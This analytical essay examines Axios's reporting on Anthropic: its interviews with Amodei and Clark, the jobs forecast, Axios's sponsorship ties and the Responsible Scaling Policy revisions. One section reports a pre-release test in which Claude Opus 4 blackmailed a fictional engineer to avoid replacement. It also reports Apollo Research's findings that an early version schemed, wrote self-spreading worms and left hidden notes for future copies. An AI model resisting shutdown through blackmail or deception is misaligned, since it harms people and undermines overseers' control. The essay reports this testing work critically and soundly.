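# Axios's coverage of Anthropic: interviews, safety claims and staff moves

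## Axios, Anthropic and the company's reputation for caution

Axios is an American news website, based in Arlington, Virginia, that covers politics, business and technology in very short articles. Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, who had worked together at the political news site Politico, founded it in 2016 and launched it in 2017. Cox Enterprises, a family-owned conglomerate, bought it in 2022 at a reported valuation of $525 million, according to *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). Most of its journalism is free, and much of it goes out as newsletters. VandeHei and Allen co-write a column, "Behind the Curtain". Paying subscribers get Axios Pro, which includes a service on technology policy. Axios also has an events arm, Axios Live, which runs company-sponsored events where politicians and executives speak.

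A typical Axios story is a few sentences and bullet points under bold labels such as "Why it matters", "The big picture", "Between the lines" and "Reality check". The labels make a story quick to read, but they also put the reporter's judgement right beside the facts, in the same type and at about the same length. For example, on September 27, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the president would dine that evening with the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Anyone could check that by the next morning. The following line, under "Why it matters", calls the dinner "an indication of thawing relations" between the company and the administration. This is the reporters' own interpretation, which they attribute to nobody. It may be a good one, but a dinner could take place without any thaw.

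### What the reputation is worth

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and companies build into their own software. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now its president, founded it in 2021 with other senior people who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The encyclopedia article *Dario Amodei* attributes the siblings' departure to differences over direction. Anthropic says it builds "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI, and Dario Amodei publicly warns about the dangers of the technology he sells. Much of Axios's coverage returns to this combination.

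Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic's shares sold at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

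A reputation for caution has commercial value for a company like Anthropic, though that value is hard to measure. Amodei said in an interview for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies using its models inside their own products, and in June 2026 Axios (2026) still described companies as its biggest customers. A business that builds Claude into its own service is exposed to Claude's failures, so it has reason to care how Anthropic tests its models.

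Recruits matter too, because the leading labs compete for the same few researchers. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Amodei asks new hires to tell the rivals they turned down why they did so, and that he expects that after five such conversations "the other company gets really sick of it". The tactic works only if recruits have a reason the rival could address, such as its safety practices.

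Anthropic's reputation for caution has worked against it with the government. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Trump administration designated it a supply chain risk. A federal judge paused the designation on March 26, 2026. Axios (2026), citing insiders, reported that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in contracts. A position that the company presents as caution threatened its sales, which is at least some evidence that the caution is more than a sales pitch.

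Investors' reaction to Anthropic's caution is the hardest to judge. In September 2026, Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* called the political attacks on Amodei's safety warnings "a worrisome proposition" for prospective shareholders. Eight weeks later the shares rose by a third at the opening. Investors may have been responding to the company's revenue, so the rise doesn't show that they liked the warnings.

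### How Axios has described the company

Axios has reported Anthropic's reputation for caution for almost three years, in slightly different words. In January 2024, introducing an interview with co-founder Jack Clark, Axios wrote that Anthropic competed closely with OpenAI but was "thought of as the slower-paced and more measured" of the two. In February 2026, as Anthropic softened the central commitment of its safety policy, an Axios (2026) newsletter referred to how the company "has long positioned itself". In September 2026, Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Anthropic "has traditionally been viewed as more publicly cautious" than other frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models.

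The first and last of these sentences omit who holds the view. The February wording is more exact because it describes the image as one Anthropic itself promotes. Mills also narrows the claim with two adverbs. "Publicly" limits it to how the company presents itself, and "traditionally" leaves open whether the view still holds.

Mills was explaining why a researcher's resignation over safety was striking, and that depended only on people believing the company was careful, whether or not they were right. But neither sentence is strong evidence of how Anthropic behaved. A test would compare the labs' actions, such as how long each held back a finished model or what each changed after a bad result, and neither article does this. The descriptions agree across 32 months, but that doesn't strengthen the evidence, since journalists can keep a reputation going that long by repeating it.

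### "AI's man of the moment"

The fullest portrait of Amodei in this run of coverage, *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026), appeared on September 28, 2026, the morning after the White House dinner. It opened with his long weekend. He had been the target of a "smear campaign" from Trump's political movement, then was mocked in a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, and then was the president's guest.

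Berkowitz praises Amodei lavishly, calling him the face of AI in America and an intellectual, plain-spoken man who has held to his positions for years. Under the label "Stunning stat", Berkowitz places him among "the most important people in human history". Less flatteringly, Berkowitz mentions that some people inside and outside Anthropic have compared the way Amodei runs it to a religious leader's, and jokes that the coming share sale could make him a multibillionaire if he doesn't scare everyone off first.

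Berkowitz makes the criticism in a single sentence, writing that the comedy sketch caught what often frustrates Amodei's allies, which is that Amodei calls for more regulation and a slowdown while advancing the theory that he and Anthropic are the best equipped to lead. This is a serious charge, and Berkowitz gives it very little support. He doesn't name or quote any of these allies, so a reader can't tell how many people hold this view or whether they work in AI. He also includes no reply from Anthropic.

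One reply to the complaint about Amodei is his hope, reported by Big Technology, that as Anthropic grows, its weight will help him influence the direction of the industry. On that account, leading and slowing down go together, because a company has to be at the front before others will copy its precautions. Critics can answer that another strong competitor makes everybody hurry. The disagreement is therefore a factual one, about whether Anthropic's presence at the front has made its rivals more careful or only faster, and the profile doesn't go into it. The passage labelled "Reality check" reports an annual revenue rate heading past $100 billion, more than ten times that of a year before. Those figures are relevant to the worry that bad press might hurt the business, but not to the complaint about Amodei.

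### The memo and the dinner

Berkowitz based the profile largely on stories his colleagues had published in the previous four days, but it is somewhat less careful than those stories.

The first was a memo attacking effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Many of its members have worked on the risks of AI. Curi and Caputo reported on September 24 that the memo was circulating in the White House. The memo's author blamed the movement for having "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network, and described their connections under the heading "The Anthropic knot". Axios had obtained the text, but readers have to take the reporters' word that it was written by an unnamed political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House.

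The two reporters pointed out that the memo brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without tying any of them directly to Amodei. They also gave Anthropic's side, from earlier interviews. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and Dario Amodei had insisted he was not a member.

One adviser's memo is weak evidence of a campaign, but two news articles support the wider pattern. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, had reported for Axios on September 15 that senior figures in the administration were attacking effective altruism. Two days later, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) wrote for the competing outlet Semafor that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Neither article confirms who wrote the memo.

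Amodei had missed a state dinner the week before because of a scheduling conflict. One source told Curi and Caputo that Trump then personally invited him to a private dinner. Mion (2026), in *Trump hosting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for private White House dinner*, reported for Fox Business that Trump confirmed the dinner within hours of the scoop. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) established that the dinner took place.

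The thaw is less certain. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few hours before the meal, Trump said of AI that he was for "Let's go and let's win". CBS News noted that he had rejected the safeguards Amodei was asking for. Berkowitz himself wrote that nothing had changed between the memo and the invitation.

The third story, *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026), appeared on the afternoon of the dinner. Curi reported that Amodei's opponents were circulating a second hostile brief, written in imitation of Trump's posting style, including a capitalised "WRONG!". Axios had reviewed the document, but Curi wrote that its origin was unclear. One source said it was likely to reach Trump. By the next morning, Berkowitz had restated this in a profile as critics "trashing him directly to the president", although Curi's story does not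 establish that Trump saw the brief.

The memo story and the dinner story both quote "one senior official" as saying that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. This is the same quotation used twice, so it counts as only one report of White House opinion.

### Money from OpenAI and from Anthropic

Axios takes money from both companies that these stories compare. The larger known arrangement is with OpenAI. In January 2025 Axios (2025) announced a three-year deal under which OpenAI would pay for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT would answer questions with attributed summaries of Axios stories, and Axios could use OpenAI's technology. Neither side has published the sum. VandeHei called it "significant" in an email to Nieman Lab, quoted in *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025), and said that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI.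 By August 2026, CJR reported, the deal had grown to cover the start-up of thirteen local newsletters, and it allowed OpenAI to train its models on Axios's free articles.

Anthropic has sponsored Axios events. Axios named it as the sponsor of a Washington event on March 24, 2026, and Axios (2026) listed it among seven sponsors of the AI+DC Summit the next day. It also sponsored an event in Salt Lake City on May 19, according to Axios' *Utah is "leading the country economically," state Rep. Dailey-Provost says* (2026). Amodei and Clark had appeared on stage with VandeHei at the September 2025 summit, before the company's first known sponsorship. Axios (2025) did not name Anthropic among that summit's sponsors.

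Sponsors of Axios events get a conversation called "View From the Top". Anthropic sponsored the March 24 event, and its head of economics, Peter McCrory, spoke with Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of Axios. The Axios write-up set McCrory's remarks apart as content from the sponsor's segment. That separation is reasonable but incomplete, because Maria Curi, who covers Anthropic and wrote or co-wrote the memo, dinner and brief stories, was one of the two journalists who moderated the rest of the event. She interviewed a member of Congress there about AI regulation.

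Axios's event write-ups disclose their sponsors, but its news stories mostly don't mention the money. CJR found that Axios leaves its OpenAI deal out of most of its coverage of the company unless the subject is media deals. *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, a July 2026 Axios story on that subject, does mention the deal. The two dinner-day stories don't disclose Anthropic's sponsorship, and neither does Mills's report on the resignation. Berkowitz's profile discusses Amodei alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without disclosing Axios's ties to either company.

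None of this shows that money influenced the coverage. Axios published internal messages in which Altman vented about Amodei, and CJR noted that it has kept reporting damaging allegations against OpenAI, including those over ChatGPT's alleged role in teenagers' suicides. Because two rivals are both paying Axios, it isn't clear which of them a bias would favour. VandeHei told CJR that readers can judge for themselves whether Axios favours a sponsor, but they would need to know who the sponsors are, and Axios did not tell them in the September profile.

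## Interviews with Dario Amodei and Jack Clark

Readers have to take less on trust in Axios's interviews with Anthropic's leaders than in its stories about memos and unnamed allies. The leaders spoke under their own names and could have complained publicly if Axios had misquoted them. But much of what they said was prediction about the technology they sell.

### Clark as an "honest broker"

Jack Clark covered technology for Bloomberg and other outlets before co-founding Anthropic. In January 2024 he was in Washington to brief lawmakers and told Axios that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" of information about AI. He said he was uneasy that the company knew so much more about the technology than lawmakers did.

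He also asked for ample funding for the federal bodies that set standards for AI and test it, a law giving people the right to know when they are talking to a machine, and clear copyright rules for training AI systems. The aim was to make AI "boring", with uniform rules and tests like those in other industries.

Clark lacked the neutrality expected of an honest broker. Copyright rules affect how much it costs Anthropic to train its models, and he said himself that one bad accident could set the industry back decades. His information may still have been accurate. He wanted the government to understand and test AI for itself, which a company that meant to mislead lawmakers would have little reason to want.

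Axios also asked Clark, for a newsletter item, whether the press was covering AI well. "Pretty much!" he answered, praising reporters for getting past the "gee-whiz stuff" to questions of power and harm. He listed three stories he would write if he still had his old job, none of them an investigation of an AI company. They were about what people do with AI, the wildest uses of consumer tools, and whether the government has the offices and money to regulate the industry.

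### "A white-collar bloodbath"

The best-known interview ran on May 28, 2025, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath" in *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen's Axios column. Amodei told them that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

In the column, VandeHei and Allen paraphrase that forecast, and they never attribute the word "bloodbath" to Amodei. His closest direct quote describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced and "20% of people don't have jobs".

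The paraphrase seems fair, because Amodei repeated the claim on CNN the same week. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an essay in which he wrote that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1 ...". "Will" is stronger than "could", but "disrupt" is weaker than Axios's "wipe out", since a job can change a great deal and still exist.

VandeHei and Allen attributed their account of how AI would replace workers to "Amodei and others", so it isn't clear how much of it is his. First, AI companies improve their models until they match people at more and more tasks. The government, afraid of losing ground to China or alarming workers, says little, and most people pay no attention. Then employers notice the savings almost all at once. They stop creating new jobs, stop filling vacancies, and finally replace their staff with agents, AI programs that carry out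 work on their own. Amodei himself was quoted on the speed of the change. Companies were then using AI mainly to help people do their jobs, and he expected them to shift towards having it do the jobs in "as little as a couple of years or less".

The column's evidence was thin for so large a forecast. To support their own statement that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, VandeHei and Allen listed job cuts at Microsoft (6,000), Walmart (1,500) and CrowdStrike (500), a total of 8,000. They quoted only CrowdStrike as blaming AI for its cuts. They also cited Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that Meta would probably have an AI as good as a mid-level engineer in 2025, and their own conversations with scores of chief executives, all of whom were trying to work out how to replace workers with AI. Those conversations are evidence that employers wanted to replace workers, but the employers were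 still waiting for AI that could do the work.

None of this supports a figure of one half or 10–20%, and the column contains no calculation for either. VandeHei and Allen quoted no labour economist. They represented "the other side" with an essay that Sam Altman had published the previous September, so it couldn't have been a reply to Amodei. They largely adopted the forecast, writing in their own voice that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it".

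### What Amodei proposed

"The first step is warn," Amodei told them. He pointed to the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular study of how people in different occupations use Claude. He also said the answer would involve taxes "on people like me", and suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to redistribute. The column's other ideas, such as retraining and better briefings for Congress, came from conversations with "Anthropic and others".

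VandeHei and Allen wrote that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion at a 3% rate would require about $33 trillion of AI revenue, more than the US economy now produces in a year. Anthropic would owe $3 billion at a revenue rate of $100 billion, roughly what Axios reported for the company in September 2026.

Amodei's proposals had become more detailed by June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted better data on displaced workers, incentives for employers to retain staff, and something like a universal basic income if demand for labour fell permanently. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes steps for a scenario with 10% unemployment, chiefly larger unemployment insurance and help with basic needs.

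### Warning as a sales pitch

Amodei said in May 2025 that he was speaking because AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He expected people to say he was hyping his product, and asked sceptics to consider "what if they're right?"

Within days, CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller*, a commentary from the network's business newsletter, compared Amodei to the head of a soda company who announces that soda-making has become so good it will ruin the economy. The writer pointed out that Amodei had cited no research for the 50% figure, and argued that he benefits when people think his product is inevitable and frighteningly powerful. Anthropic had released a new Claude days before. VandeHei and Allen had noticed the same irony, since Amodei had spent the day of the interview on stage promoting it.

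Axios later raised the commercial motive itself. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) ended with a reminder that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, to attract users and investors. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that some people saw an Anthropic employee's post about extinction as "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale. Axios responded that others had shared the employee's view for years, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company.

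In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark the marketing question. Clark said that technology companies had lost the public's trust by making overly optimistic predictions, such as those about social media, and that repeating the mistake would be negligent.

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but not to think the forecast false. Dario Amodei had offered very little evidence in May 2025. The token tax counts somewhat in his favour because it would cost Anthropic money, though proposing a tax costs nothing. In his June 2026 essay, he promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals. Spending that money on laws that hurt Anthropic's own profits would be much better evidence of sincerity than an interview.

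Other critics disputed the economics. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban, quoted by CNN, wrote that the country once had more than two million secretaries, plus separate staff to take dictation, and that new companies would again create more jobs than AI removed. VandeHei and Allen had conceded that this had happened before, but thought AI would affect jobs faster and in more occupations at once. Office technology replaced secretaries over decades, so Cuban's example is weak evidence against a spike in unemployment within five years, though it is better evidence against unemployment that stays high.

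CNN also consulted Aaron Sojourner, a labour economist, who calculated that 10% growth with 20% unemployment would require labour productivity to jump by about 30%, compared with growth of 2% to 3% when offices adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s. This shows how far Amodei's scenario is from precedent, but it doesn't refute him, because he thinks AI is unprecedented.

### The forecast eighteen months on

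Amodei's account has shifted back and forth since the column. On May 5, 2026, at an Anthropic event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he brought up the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that people burned more coal once steam engines used it more efficiently. Similarly, if AI makes legal work cheap, so many more people may buy it that demand for lawyers rises. Amodei said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time.

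Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported this for Fortune as a change of narrative. He suggested that Amodei had either seen new evidence or found the old message too damaging during the company's fight with the Pentagon. But Amodei had added almost at once that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could strain the economy's ability to adjust. The next month he wrote that enduring job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (Business Today, 2026). He seems to have held both views throughout and stressed a different one each time. The marketing theory doesn't help much here, because if he was selling both when he alarmed people and when he reassured them, the theory fits anything he might say.

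In July the contradiction came from inside Anthropic, when its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. He found that unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not worsened relative to unemployment among workers in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory attributed this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. There is no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. But McCrory also found that employers had become slower to hire young people in the exposed jobs.

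McCrory works for Anthropic too, and a calm labour market suits the company as it is about to sell shares. But he used government data that other economists can check, and Yale's Budget Lab had reached a similar result earlier. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that the lab's researchers found no discernible disruption to the broader labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

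The best evidence on Amodei's side is about hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and the researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". That matches the first step described in the May 2025 column, in which employers stop adding jobs before they dismiss anyone. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was also 3% to 8% below its average since 2021.

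The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends on the trend line. The chart in the Axios story extends growth from 2005 to 2019, while Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 in a group of white-collar industries and finds a gap twice as large. Even the larger gap is only about 8% of the jobs he expected, far less than half, though neither calculation isolates entry-level jobs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported unemployment of 5.6% among new graduates in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and said AI might be partly responsible.

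The latest figures are mixed. In October 2026 employers advertised 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance than in September, and 108,000 more in professional and business services, according to Irwin (2026) in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Both fields look among the most exposed to AI. In November the economy lost 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*.

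The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026) noted in the Fiscal Times article *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Counting all of those people as unemployed would still leave the rate below 5%.

The early end of Amodei's window has passed without the spike, and unemployment would have to more than double to reach 10% by the late end, May 2030. McCrory's forecast of no noticeable AI-driven rise runs only to the middle of 2027, so both men could still be right. The claim about half of entry-level jobs will be harder to check, because Amodei hasn't said which jobs he includes or what would count as "disrupted". His January 2026 essay also restated the window as one to five years without mentioning the original starting date, so a reader could now take it to end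 in January 2031.

### A 25% chance of "really, really badly"

VandeHei interviewed Amodei and Clark together on stage at Axios's AI+ DC Summit on September 17, 2025. He asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios's *Amodei on AI* (2025).

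Those numbers add up to 100%, so they leave no room for a middling outcome, and it's hard to say where a world with cancer cured and 20% unemployment would belong. Amodei also didn't quite answer the question. Many very bad outcomes would leave humanity alive, so his figure for extinction could be well below 25%. A year later, Axios listed his 25% beside Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction, as if both men had estimated the same thing.

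Amodei was more careful about jobs than the May column had made him sound. "You can't be sure," he said, but mass displacement was "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt it had to warn people. Clark said the country would need a policy response "at the scale of disruption we expect in the next five years". Unlike the May column, Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) included a direct reply. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser interviewed at the same summit, thought such plans underestimated how well people and companies adapt.

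### Clark on AI that builds its successor

In May 2026 Mike Allen interviewed Clark about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. Axios published a video of the conversation and a *Behind the Curtain* column (2026) headlined "Intelligence explosion". Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. He said a person could tell the system "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do the rest alone.

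The estimate came from Clark's newsletter, *Import AI*. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported that he put the chance by 2027 at 30% and argued mainly from public benchmarks, such as a test of how well models solve real software problems. Progress on such tests is strong evidence that AI can do more of the engineering, but weaker evidence that it can come up with new research ideas. Clark told Allen that until now people have always had to supply those ideas. His forecast depends on that changing within two and a half years.

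Axios fairly called the announcement "a positioning play" by a company with a brand to protect, but elsewhere it overstated what Anthropic had said. Anthropic committed to publishing more detail about how AI tools speed up its work. Axios "translated" this as a promise to tell the public when the machine starts building itself, which is a much larger commitment. In June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) opened by attributing to Anthropic the view that AI "will" soon be able to advance itself without people, although the passages it quoted from the company's post use "could" and "if that happens".

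Anthropic gave Axios the May research agenda and Amodei's January essay before publication. Neither resulting column quotes anyone outside the company.

### Where the two men differ

Thompson asked Clark in March 2026 whether he shared Amodei's forecast of unemployment as high as 20%. "I don't agree with this," Clark said. One of his reasons was that the outcome is a choice, because an economy growing that fast could pay for more teachers and nurses. Amodei would probably accept that, since he too wants governments to step in. Clark's other reason was timing, on which the two do disagree. Clark reads the data as showing that big changes in employment take a long time to work through an economy, while Amodei's forecast depends on them happening within five years.

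A model by Anthropic's economists helps show where the dispute lies. *What will our economic future look like?*, released in September 2026, sets out three scenarios for 2030, and unemployment leaves its historical range only in the most extreme. That scenario would probably require both AI that improves itself and very fast adoption by employers. Clark thinks self-improving AI is more likely than not by the end of 2028, but he doubts employers will adopt AI that quickly, so he can expect an intelligence explosion without expecting mass unemployment. The model leaves out policy responses and recessions, and some of the economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment.

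The interviews show what Amodei and Clark said, but not that it is true. Even the evidence that Amodei made the jobs forecast rests partly on his having repeated it elsewhere. How much to believe him depends on the subject. At the September 2025 summit he also said that Claude was writing the "vast majority" of the code for its own future versions, as Axios (2025) reported the same day. He was in a very good position to know that, but readers had no way to check it. He has no such advantage over other forecasters on unemployment, and readers can check his forecast against the figures the Labor Department publishes every month.

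## Reports on model releases and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document describing tests and safeguards, with each major model. It also posts every version of its safety policy online. Readers can therefore check much of what Axios writes about Claude against these documents, which they can't do with a memo that only the reporters have seen.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

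Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of alignment, which is how far a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Axios published *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) the next day.

In the test behind that headline, Anthropic gave Opus 4 fictional emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that an engineer was having an affair. When Anthropic prompted it to consider its next steps, the model often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this 84% of the time when the replacement had similar values to its own, and more often when the values differed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters (2025). Anthropic had designed the scenario so that "the model's only options were blackmail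 or accepting its replacement", according to the system card, as quoted by Quartz.

Axios told readers that the emails were fictional and that the episode came from "one scenario" in testing, so a careful reader could work out that nobody had blackmailed a real engineer. But Axios didn't explain that Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model only two options, which made blackmail sound more like ordinary behaviour. It also replaced the 84% rate with "on multiple occasions", which made blackmail sound rarer than it was in the test. Readers needed both facts because the rate, though very high, comes from that restricted scenario and doesn't measure how often Claude would try blackmail in normal use. Anthropic called such behaviour "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, according to IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers'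 in Shutdown Test*.

Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In a one-line summary at the top of the Fortune article *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, published the same day, Nolan (2025) wrote that the model "often turned to blackmail" in "a fictional test". Axios's website headline claimed only that the model had an ability, which the test supports, but Axios sent the story to newsletter subscribers under a sharper headline, "Anthropic's new model has a dark side".

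Axios was more precise about the early version of the model. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, found that this version schemed and deceived more than any frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Fortune (2025) reported the same finding. Axios specified that the advice covered internal use as well as public release. It also quoted Apollo on the model's attempts to write self-spreading computer worms and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo had tested a snapshot from before Anthropic added the final safeguards. Axios wrote "early version" and mentioned "safety fixes" two paragraphs later, but did not explicitly connect the two.

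Axios also went beyond the system card by pressing Anthropic's executives about the results at the company's developer conference. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, said "we ended up in a really good spot" but added that such behaviour justified robust testing. Dario Amodei said that once models could threaten humanity, testing would no longer be enough, and developers would have to understand a model's workings well enough to be certain it was safe. He thought no model had reached that point.

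Aengus Lynch, an Anthropic safety researcher, posted that "It's not just Claude" and that he saw similar blackmail across frontier models. Someone who read only the Axios story might conclude that Claude was unusually dangerous. Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for publishing safety reports late or not at all, and reporters have no blackmail test to write about when a company publishes nothing. A commentary in Fortune (2025) praised Anthropic's openness and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from copying it.

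### What "Level 3" meant

Axios reported that Anthropic was classifying Opus 4 as "a Level 3 on the company's four-point scale", mainly because of the risk from nuclear and biological weapons. It didn't name the policy behind the scale, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first issued in September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks from its models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had taken effect eight days before the release. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must strengthen its deployment safeguards, which make the model harder to misuse, and its security safeguards,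 which make it harder to steal. Anthropic groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the standard for all its earlier models, and ASL-3 adds protection against determined misuse and against theft by non-state attackers.

The policy requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is comfortably below it. A move to ASL-3 may therefore mean only that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, but Axios wrote that Anthropic considered the model "so powerful" that it belonged at Level 3. Since October 2024, the levels had described safeguards rather than models. Axios's phrase "four-point scale" also made the system sound more finished than it was, because Anthropic had left everything from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined.

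Axios also reported that Anthropic had added safety measures, but didn't mention that version 2.2 of the policy had just narrowed one of them. The ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the model. Anthropic argued that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that very few employees would be capable of theft. Anthropic may be right, but a reader judging the new measures would want to know about the change.

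### The commitment Anthropic dropped

In version 2.2, Anthropic called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If it couldn't introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at once, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

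A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which it previously required at higher thresholds. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety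 Roadmap, a list of goals it described as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, still doesn't restore the commitment after four revisions. Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has a significant lead, it will delay for as long as the lead lasts. It will also delay if all its competitors with such AI have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In all other cases, including the one that worries Anthropic most, where careless rivals are close behind, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

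The revisions allow more outside scrutiny of Anthropic's Risk Reports but require less internal scrutiny. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

In version 3.0, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) named three problems that together had strained the old policy: its tests sometimes couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels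 were very hard for one company to meet alone.

The central criticism came from Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, who argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have cost the company money and so shown that it took the danger seriously. Admitting a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifying the release wouldn't have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. In October 2026, for instance, it announced that, by its own comparison, it had met a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

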